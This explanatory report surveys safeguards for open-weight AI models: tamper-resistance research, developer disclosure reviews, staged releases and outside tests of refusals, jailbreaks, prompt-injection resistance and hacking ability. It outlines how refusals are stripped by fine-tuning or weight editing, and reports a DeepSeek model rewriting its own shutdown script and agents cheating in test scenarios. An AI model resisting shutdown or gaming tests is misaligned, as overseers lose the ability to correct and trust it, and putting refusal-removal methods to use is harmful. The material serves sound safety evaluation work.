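The protection turned out to be weaker than this. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran three of the original attacks on the published TAR model with the original code, five times each, changing only the random element. The most successful run of each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. The original evaluation had recorded two of the three attacks as complete failures and the third as a partial success.

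An earlier version of the TAR model also had a weakness that involved no tampering. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the ordinary chat format, its score rose from about 25% to more than 45%, so it had kept much of the knowledge. TAR's developers released a corrected version, but it often gave nonsensical answers even to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" The corrected version scored 4.8% on a standard test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% before the safeguard.

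When Qi and colleagues re-tested RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards noise, several runs of the same attack broke it too. Their main point is that a defence can look strong because its makers tried too few attacks. They don't conclude that tamper resistance is hopeless, since such methods may still make attacks harder.

Later work has confirmed this. *TamperBench* (2026), a free set of tests, subjected 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering and found that the defences developers add after pretraining mostly failed. Papers that introduce defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but when outsiders test them, even the best withstand only several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate and damaged other abilities.

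### Could a less careful developer use these methods?

Anyone can download the code for TAR, RMU and O'Brien's filter, but only data filtering comes close to being usable by a developer that wants a good product. TAR damages a model's general ability, and few companies would accept that for protection a patient attacker can remove. RMU does far less damage, but fine-tuning undoes it so easily that it protects open weights mainly against people who don't try to remove it.

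Filtering takes little computing. O'Brien's run used about 2,900 chip-hours, or roughly $8,600 at an assumed $3 an hour. If the cost grows in proportion to the data, filtering 15 trillion tokens would cost about $240,000, which is small compared with the cost of pretraining on them. Staff time is the harder part, because someone has to define the hazard, find experts to label examples, and cover every language in the training data. O'Brien's blocklist and classifier dealt with one subject.

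Larger models may also need stricter filters if they learn more from the few documents that slip through. Rathi and Radford instead found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

The loss of useful knowledge is likely to worry a commercial lab more. O'Brien deliberately designed the filter to remove too much rather than too little, and the benchmarks might not measure what the model lost. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text rather than hazardous text, and finds that sufficiently large models extract useful information even from very noisy data. A lab that believes this will be reluctant to discard 8% of its documents.

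The trade-off is worst in hacking, because attackers use the same knowledge that defenders and ordinary programmers need. *Open Technical Problems* lists this as an open question. All the filtering experiments described here concern biology or medicine, so a lab has little to copy for hacking, where open-weight models have advanced most visibly.

Checking whether a safeguard holds up also costs money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did this with its best training methods and its own specialists. A smaller lab could run *TamperBench* for much less, but it would learn less about what a well-funded attacker could do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers ran rigorous safety evaluations of their models.

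Timing may be the biggest obstacle to filtering pretraining data. A developer can add refusal training in the last weeks before a release, but it has to choose its filter before pretraining, and it may learn only at the end of the run that the filter was too weak. It would then have to start again or release the model anyway. Companies that build on someone else's base model can't filter its pretraining data. A lab's choice of filter also affects later releases, because labs reuse their base models. Kimi K2.5, for example, inherited whatever hazardous knowledge K2's base model had picked up.

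## What open-weight developers report doing

Two reviews examined what developers write about their own releases, and both found that developers report very little about their use of these safeguards.

### Ten popular families

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of ten families of open-weight language models. They took the most downloaded model from each of the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads, as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released a foundation model that year. They recorded how much each developer had written about five measures: curating the training data for safety, training the model to resist tampering, testing it under tampering, releasing it in stages, and using provenance methods, which help people trace where copies of a model have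 gone.

None of the ten developers mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance, so the table shows only the other two measures.

| Model family | Developer | Data curation for safety | Tampering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences | No mention |
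| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A dedicated section | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML, a Chinese university group | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

All five American developers wrote something about curating data for safety. Of the other five, four Chinese and one South Korean, only Alibaba did, in at most three sentences. Ten model families are too few to support strong conclusions, and the difference may reflect what developers document as much as how they train their models.

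The figure of six out of ten also makes the field look better than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the longer accounts describe safety examples added late in training, whereas the protection that best survives tampering comes from removing hazardous text before pretraining. The length of an account also doesn't show whether the measure worked. OpenAI wrote a paragraph about filtering gpt-oss's data, but in its own tests, cutting the biology datasets had no substantial effect. Casper and colleagues say their table is not a scorecard, and that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing.

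The review selected models by popularity, which produced an odd sample. It includes LLaDA-8B, a small research model whose developers had little reason to write about tampering, but no models from Meta, Mistral or Moonshot. It also doesn't count guard models, because anyone who has the weights can switch them off, so Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA get no credit for theirs.

Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video generators that other researchers had named as common tools for making deepfakes. Only two of the generators' reports, for Black Forest Labs' FLUX and Alibaba's Wan2.x, mention curating data for safety, each in one to three sentences. The reports for Stable Diffusion 1.x, Stable Video Diffusion, Tencent's HunyuanVideo and Lightricks' LTX-Video mention none of the five measures. The FLUX report may not describe the model people were misusing, because it is the only technical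 report for any FLUX model and came out after the research that named FLUX. This record is worse than the language models', even though people already use modified image generators to make child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI is the exception on tampering tests. It gave outside reviewers an early draft of its method and first results, and METR (2025) published its review that October. METR checked how OpenAI had tried to fine-tune gpt-oss for harm in two of the three areas that OpenAI tracks (biology and chemistry, and hacking). METR did not judge whether OpenAI should have released the weights.

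### Thirty-seven families

In May 2026 the American research organisation RAND published a broader review by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They observe that developers mostly test open-weight models with practices designed for closed ones, which miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four evaluation approaches to cover those risks, and compare them with what developers did for 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026.

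One of the 37 families met all four criteria, and most, meaning at least 19, met none. The most likely candidate for the one that met all four is gpt-oss, because Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. A model released after their review could also qualify.

The two reviews are not fully independent, because Casper worked on both. But the RAND review covers almost four times as many families as the earlier one, so a few odd choices matter less. It also includes another six months of releases. If developers had only needed time to adopt tests that were new in 2025, more of them should have met the standards by April 2026.

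### What the silence could mean

Casper and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the missing reports. Developers may not be using the techniques, they may be using them without writing about it, or the techniques may not yet be good enough to use. The most plausible explanation varies by safeguard.

#### Tampering tests

A lack of methods can't explain why open-weight developers don't report what their models can do once refusals are removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, free software from the non-profit FAR.AI, removes a model's refusals and measures the capabilities that remain. It can remove refusals by fine-tuning the model on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. It can also remove them without training, by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, finding the pattern associated with refusing, and editing the weights so that the pattern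 can't occur.

The toolkit then multiplies the share of questions about hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right and complies with 5% of the requests. Its score is 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.035. If compliance rises to 95% once the refusals are removed, the score becomes 0.665, which is 19 times higher. A developer that tests only the version it intends to release would see only the lower score. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the gap between the two scores grew with the size of the model.

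Cost is also a poor excuse. Casper and colleagues estimate that some fine-tuning attacks take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The toolkit handles models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight high-end chips, so it could not process Kimi K3, which is roughly nine times that size. But a company that has just trained such a model already has the equipment to fine-tune it.

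There is some evidence that developers test without publishing. In July 2025 the toolkit's developers noted that Meta said it had evaluated Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing any assessment of them against its own safety framework, which did not commit it to publishing one.

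DeepSeek's safety reporting changed over time. The same July survey found that the company had published no safety evaluations for R1 or any other model. That September, *Nature* published a longer, peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite that version when they warn that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still get past a model's refusals, and that later fine-tuning can further weaken the model's protections. It is unclear whether DeepSeek had studied safety before the January release or did so for the peer reviewers. Either way, anyone who judged the company by its first report would have underestimated what it eventually disclosed.

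Still, it is more likely that most developers did not run tampering tests. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published long accounts of their models cheating in training, so they don't hide every bad result. OpenAI showed that a developer can use a reassuring tampering test to defend a release, so a company that had one would have a reason to mention it. A company with an alarming result would not, but outsiders could discover the problem by running the tests themselves on the published weights.

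#### Tamper-resistant training

In this case, the lack of a good method is probably enough to explain this. The known techniques either damage the model or fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning by outside attackers, so a commercial lab has little to adopt.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for several released models, including GLM-4.6, Qwen3 and xAI's Grok 1. For GLM-4.6 and Qwen3, the institute cites Hugging Face, where the developers post the models, so its finding may also mean only that the developers didn't mention any safeguards. The thousands of modified models without refusals that 10a Labs counted are better evidence. They show that any attempts to prevent tampering often failed, though they can't rule out that some developers tried.

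#### Data filtering

Removing hazardous text before pretraining works well enough to use, at least for biology. Developers could show whether they do it, and how thoroughly, by publishing their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the projects that do publish data and code, which are mostly non-profit or academic, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia. Lambert places NVIDIA in between because it releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

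Outsiders can test indirectly whether a developer filtered hazardous material out of a model's training data. They can remove the model's refusals, ask it specialist questions about the hazardous subject, and measure how much further training it needs to answer them. If the material was filtered out, the model should do badly at first and improve slowly. The test would reveal that filtering was weak or absent, but not which.

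Cryptography might one day let a developer show directly, with a "proof of training", that it had left a certain kind of document out of its training data, without revealing the rest of that data. Casper and colleagues report that generating such proofs for a large training run would take too much computing to be practical.

#### Provenance

Developers could mark their weights with a hidden signature, so that investigators who find a harmful model can tell which model it came from. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to estimate whether one was derived from the other. Neither method is ready for wide use. Ordinary changes such as compressing or merging models can erase many signatures, and tracing the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons.

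Developers also have an unusual reason not to disclose signatures, because describing one in detail makes it easier to remove. Some of the ten may therefore have marked their models without saying so. But tracing a model mostly helps other people investigate misuse, so the developer would do the work of adding a signature for little benefit.

#### Staged release

Of the five measures, staged release is the easiest for outsiders to check. A developer that gives a few testers access, then opens a hosted service, and publishes the weights last leaves a record of dates. Staged release also needs no new technique, and OpenAI spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019. Casper and colleagues discuss more elaborate versions, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's server, or encrypting it so that it runs only with the developer's help. Current encryption tools can handle models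 with tens of millions of parameters, but Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

Developers that reported no staged release in 2025 most likely had not tried one, although some may have run private trials before launch. In August 2026, a large Chinese developer tried a staged release.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would spend two weeks testing and strengthening its controls before releasing them. A year earlier, Z.ai's documents for GLM-4.5 had mentioned none of the five measures.

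According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Wider access and a hosted service followed, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its evaluations and preparations. Tse and colleagues' framework, which appeared in November, sorts releases into three zones. A developer can publish the weights in the green zone, should restrict or stage access in the yellow zone while it puts other protections in place, and should suspend the release in the red zone. They present GLM-5.3 as an example of the staged approach.

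This account calls for some caution because three Z.ai employees helped write the framework, and its source for the GLM-5.3 release is a statement Z.ai posted on launch day, before the weights came out. The account is therefore better evidence of the plan than of what happened during the two weeks. Tse and colleagues also don't describe what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed anything as a result.

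The delay was a safety measure in that Z.ai gave safety as its reason beforehand and arranged safety tests. TechNode (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai credited the gains to later training, so any filtering of the pretraining data had happened long before the delay. In two weeks Z.ai could strengthen refusal training, but that is the safeguard people most easily remove. Anthropic's researchers still got past GLM-5.3's refusals in most of their attempts, using simple methods.

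The company had also announced the length of the delay on the first day. An evaluation with a fixed end date can improve a model, but it is less likely to stop its release. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, cites a judgement that serious research on a model's effects in society takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years, which puts two weeks at or below the bottom of the range.

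The delay probably did more for defenders, who could use the model to test their own software before attackers could run unmonitored copies. Anthropic had done something similar with Mythos Preview about four months earlier, though that doesn't prove Z.ai was copying. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the main difference. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, and can keep that rule indefinitely, while Z.ai's restriction ended when it published the weights.

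The two weeks would have been a good time for a tampering test. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under harmful fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release", and advise developers to test again whenever they change how they train a finished model. Z.ai made such a change between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. They cite GLM-5.3 only for its staged access, and it is unclear whether Z.ai ran a tampering test. Because Z.ai's name is on the framework, outsiders can at least hold its next release to that standard.

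### Other gaps between launch and weights

Moonshot waited almost as long, publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after launching the model, but there is no similar public statement that it waited for safety reasons. Six days after the launch, AI Safety in China listed "Kimi curbs cyber offense" among its topics. This suggests some work on misuse at about that time, but the listing does not connect that work with the delay.

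Developers also have a commercial reason to wait. Until they publish the weights, no other host can sell the model, so they collect all the early revenue. Launching first and publishing the weights later has become common enough that Mozilla's 1 September ranking of the top ten models has a separate category for models whose developers have promised weights but not yet released them. Z.ai released another model in stages that month or shortly before, without presenting the delay as a precaution. It put GLM-5.3 Flash, a model with 320 billion parameters, on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha, and confirmed that the model was its own only after it had become popular. It then released the weights under a licence with almost no restrictions on use.

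A developer may delay releasing weights by about two weeks to evaluate safety, get a head start on sales, or do a trial run, and outsiders can't tell which from the dates alone. They could count the delay as adoption of a safety technique only if they knew what the developer tested, what would have made it delay the weights further, and what changed before the release. Z.ai has published an outline of what it tested, along with GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks.

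## How the models of less careful developers behave under test

Z.ai chose which results to publish with GLM-5.3, but at least four outside groups ran tests of their own choosing on its predecessor, GLM-5.2, within two months of that model's release on 16 June 2026. GLM-5.2 worked on hacking tasks for all of them, though two reported seemingly opposite results on how often it refused.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

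SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The Next Web reported in early August that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI also judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both subjects, so its compliance could do more harm than a weak model's.

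CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) found that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests CAISI had written, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It also refused most of them when CAISI added jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusals. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and kept the one that worked best. On GLM-5.2, even that one tended to make the answers less detailed.

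CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a test built at Carnegie Mellon University, and the model never refused. In each task, the model receives a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build an attack that exploits the flaw. It works alone for up to 300 messages.

The wording of the tasks probably explains the difference. CAISI's 30 requests were openly malicious, while the ten exploit tasks looked like ordinary security research. SaferAI's tasks were probably more like the exploit tasks. A real attacker has no reason to reveal bad intentions, so the exploit tasks are the better guide to how much GLM-5.2's refusals would hinder one.

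On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. The test measured how often the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether their answers were right.

GLM-5.2 did best at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read. CAISI planted 31 publicly known attacks in simulated emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as closed American ones. Customers pay for this kind of safety because businesses don't want an assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

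### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the date by which it had promised to release the weights. The testers therefore presumably used a hosted copy, which could still have had a filter. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

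Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious result, in which an attacker can run any code on the target machine. The strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the strongest American models to between steps 28 and 29.

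The averages don't show that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Until shortly before, only a few closed models had done this, and the best of them succeed in six or seven attempts out of ten. The simulated network has no defenders and a deliberately planted way in, so the result applies to small, badly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. But an attacker can rerun the model until it succeeds, and if they have a copy of the weights, no one can stop them by closing their account.

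AISI's July tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The model refused only a few times, mostly on tasks that involved working out what a finished program does, and the refusals barely hindered the testers. In September 2025, CAISI found that an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers added a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it used for comparison. GLM-5.2's refusal results ten months later look much better, though it comes from a different developer and CAISI had changed its tests.

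### A Chinese institute's results

A Chinese body has reached findings similar to those of CAISI, whose place in a government that competes with China over AI could bias its work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry that helps set national AI standards. In November 2025 it published full results, summarised by AI Safety in China, for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

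CAICT rated one of the models "controllable", its best rating, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. In the tests where a person describes a program in words and the model writes it, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Without any changes, 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attacks on their safeguards, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose. The overall ratings covered faulty code as well as misuse.

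CAICT observed that Chinese safety tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests focus more on extreme risks. A Chinese developer could therefore do a lot of safety work and still score badly with CAISI or SaferAI. Because Beijing could stop companies from publishing weights, Webster (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Webster adds that officials may expect American labs to run into the worst dangers first, giving China time to react.

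### Weak safeguards on closed models

The non-profit FAR.AI measures how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026) compares four closed models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

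The result for Grok fits xAI's poor ratings for safety practice. Google's result is harder to explain by carelessness, because Google publishes safety methods and fully controls its service. Even so, someone could break its model for the price of a cheap phone. Both companies can at least repair their services afterwards.

The security company Gray Swan covers more developers in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 78 model reports by early December 2026. Its tests of chemical and biological safeguards each cover 54 models and measure the chance that a single attempt gets through. That chance was 1.4% in chemistry and 2.9% in biology for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. A separate test puts agents through 25 ordinary scenarios and counts how often they cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6%.

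Gray Swan also pays people to attack models whose names it hides. In a competition from 16 to 27 November, attacks on 24 models succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3% of attempts, and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from NVIDIA's mostly open family, at 11.4%. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed about 3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra and 70% of the time against Nemotron.

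In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which apparently describes the same tracker, Whitehead (2026) reports that open-weight models did worst when they worked as agents. The tracker's results call for some caution. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, which also makes them hard for outsiders to check. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, also joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models rank well.

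### The trend since 2025

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has run its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform since late 2025 to track whether followers are improving, which single tests can't show. The platform covers hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control (behaviour that could let an AI system escape human oversight). Each model gets a capability score for what it can do in an area and a safety score for how well it refuses or behaves. A risk index rises with the capability score and falls with the safety score.

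The first report covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, as of the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index of any model had risen by 31% in hacking, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. This measure is a running maximum, so it can never fall and doesn't describe the typical model. It does suit open-weight models, because the riskiest one released stays available.

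OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. The risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in hacking, biology and chemistry. Grok's index rose sharply in loss of control, and that of Hunyuan, made by the Chinese company Tencent, rose steeply in biology. Overall, open-weight and closed models were about equally capable and equally safe, except that open-weight models scored notably lower in biology. The closed group included both Grok and Claude, which helps to explain why openness made so little difference to the average.

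The safety scores came from several tests, and most models did badly on at least some of them.

| Test in the 2025 baseline | What it measures | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 40% refused over 80% | 35% refused under 50% |
| SOSBench, biology | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused under 20% |
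| SOSBench, chemistry | Refusal of harmful chemistry questions | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused under 40% |
| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

The two biology tests measure the same thing but give quite different results, which is a reason not to conclude much from any one refusal rate. On StrongReject, only the GPT and Claude families scored above 80 throughout.

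In the platform's first-quarter report, published on 29 May 2026, Concordia AI found that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. Refusals are easy to add in preference training, and outsiders quickly notice when they are missing. Honesty, which Concordia AI treats as an early sign of loss-of-control risk, is harder to train and to observe.

Then on 12 August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold, far more than the rises of 17% to 50% in the baseline, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform had moved to a second version on 19 July, so some of the increase may come from new tests. Still, a rise is believable given how fast hacking ability grew in the first half of 2026.

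A model can refuse more dangerous requests than its predecessor and still pose more risk if its capability grows faster than its refusals improve. Suppose, as a simplified version of such an index, that risk is a capability score multiplied by the share of dangerous requests a model answers. A model that scores 20 and answers 60% of them has a risk of 12. A successor that scores 80 and answers 40% has a risk of 32, though its developer could truthfully report a large improvement in refusals.

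### Why a refusal rate can mislead

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect refusal rate but is useless. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack by OpenAI's models. Defenders need help with many of the same tasks as attackers, so the readiness to help that SaferAI counted against the model was valuable to Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, which a hospital can't do. Neither a score of zero nor Claude's near-total refusal shows which of them is right. A test would also have to include legitimate requests and count how many the model refused.

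A score also depends on how the testers ran the model. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, as someone running the model at home would. It tested the American models with the filters that public users get. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker would face, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from Z.ai's training and how much from the missing filters. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own service might behave differently.

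Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the August version of the model with and without added guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, published in November, but agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the biggest gain in biology.

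In a test of loss of control, the model rewrote the script that was about to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI urges caution about this result because the model's output often suggested that it had detected the test. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, or may treat the test as a game. Still, with guardrails, DeepSeek's model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models, and without them it broke safety rules much more often.

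Finally, a weak model can be fairly harmless without refusing anything. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released by Moonshot in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model of its day but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking. Poor refusals mattered less when models were that weak. Irregular, a security company, reports in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GLM-5.2 performs in the range of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 but less reliably. It made real progress on open-ended research tasks but solved none.

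This defence gets weaker with every release. Within about five weeks of GLM-5.2's release, Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack that GLM-5.2 got less than halfway through on average. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's August model trailed the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas tested, including harmful manipulation. But the model could help people find and exploit software flaws, and it beat expert or other human baselines on some biology benchmarks. Concordia AI concludes that lower ability doesn't necessarily mean lower risk once a model is in use.

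### Signs of change

DeepSeek had published no safety evaluations by mid-2025, so paying for an outside test is new for the company. Concordia AI found the August version substantially safer than the April version and less able to manipulate people without their noticing. That version also refused much more often to persuade people on harmful topics, though still clearly less often than the other models in the comparison.

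Moonshot went further by trying to limit its model's hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) carried the news from Reuters on 24 October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only as a service. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same story, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and its reinforcement learning environments. The aim was to reduce the model's ability to find and exploit flaws while keeping its general programming skill.

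Moonshot, a large follower, had thus applied data filtering to hacking, where published experiments offered little to copy. The effect was modest. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the filtered model scored 81%, and a version without the measures scored 90.5%. The filtered model still did better than Kimi's previous version, so the measures only slowed the growth of Kimi's hacking ability.

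Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing open weights that would raise the absolute limit of hacking ability. That limit rises whenever another developer releases a stronger model, as does the standard OpenAI used to justify releasing gpt-oss. Two months earlier, Z.ai had taken the opposite approach. Axios reported that the company had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, having it practise in controlled environments.

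Moonshot may also have been reacting to the Chinese government, which had proposed new export controls a week before the announcement. They would ban technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. The company's 81% comes from its own test of the model as released. Since the weights are public, AISI or CAISI could fine-tune the model on the kind of data Moonshot removed and see how quickly the missing ability comes back.

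## The Seoul commitments and whether smaller signatories kept them

Moonshot chose its own limit on Kimi's hacking ability and announced it together with the model. Twenty other organisations have promised governments that they will set such limits in advance, publish them, and hold back any model that they can't keep within the limits. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a safety framework. Most of the other eight make open-weight models.

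### What the signatories promised

Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at an AI summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments in Seoul. AGORA's database of AI policies includes the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

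The framework had to set thresholds, meaning levels of risk that the company would consider intolerable without added protection. The company also had to explain how it chose them and what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not keep the risk below a threshold, it agreed not to develop or release the model.

Suppose a company's threshold is a model that can help an untrained person make a known pathogen. Before releasing a new model, the company would test how close the model comes to that threshold. If the model crossed it, the company would have to add safeguards until the remaining risk was acceptable, or not release the model.

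This restricts open-weight developers more than closed ones. A closed company can count its filters and account bans as protection, but an open-weight company can't, so it might have to withhold a model that a closed company could release.

The Seoul commitments provide for no penalties or inspectors. They also cover only "frontier" AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose models trail by six months could argue that it has nothing to report. That argument conflicts with their purpose, since a threshold is useful only if the company sets it before its models reach it.

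Four more companies joined on Friday 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. They were NVIDIA, the Californian coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The Paris summit began the following Monday, so they could meet the deadline only if they already had something to publish, as Magic did.

### Who published a framework

On 8 February 2025, METR listed policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Magic had published theirs in 2024, and Cohere published its policy in February 2025. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve frameworks.

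| Signatory | What it published | First version | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Version 3.4 by November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
| Google (DeepMind) | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
| Naver, South Korea | AI Safety Framework | Mid-2024 | Still listed December 2025 |
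| Magic, US (joined 2025) | AGI Readiness Policy | Mid-2024 | Still listed December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework by June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Still listed December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Still listed December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 | Revised August 2025 |
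| G42, Abu Dhabi | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | Still listed December 2025 |
| Cohere, Canada | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Still listed December 2025 |
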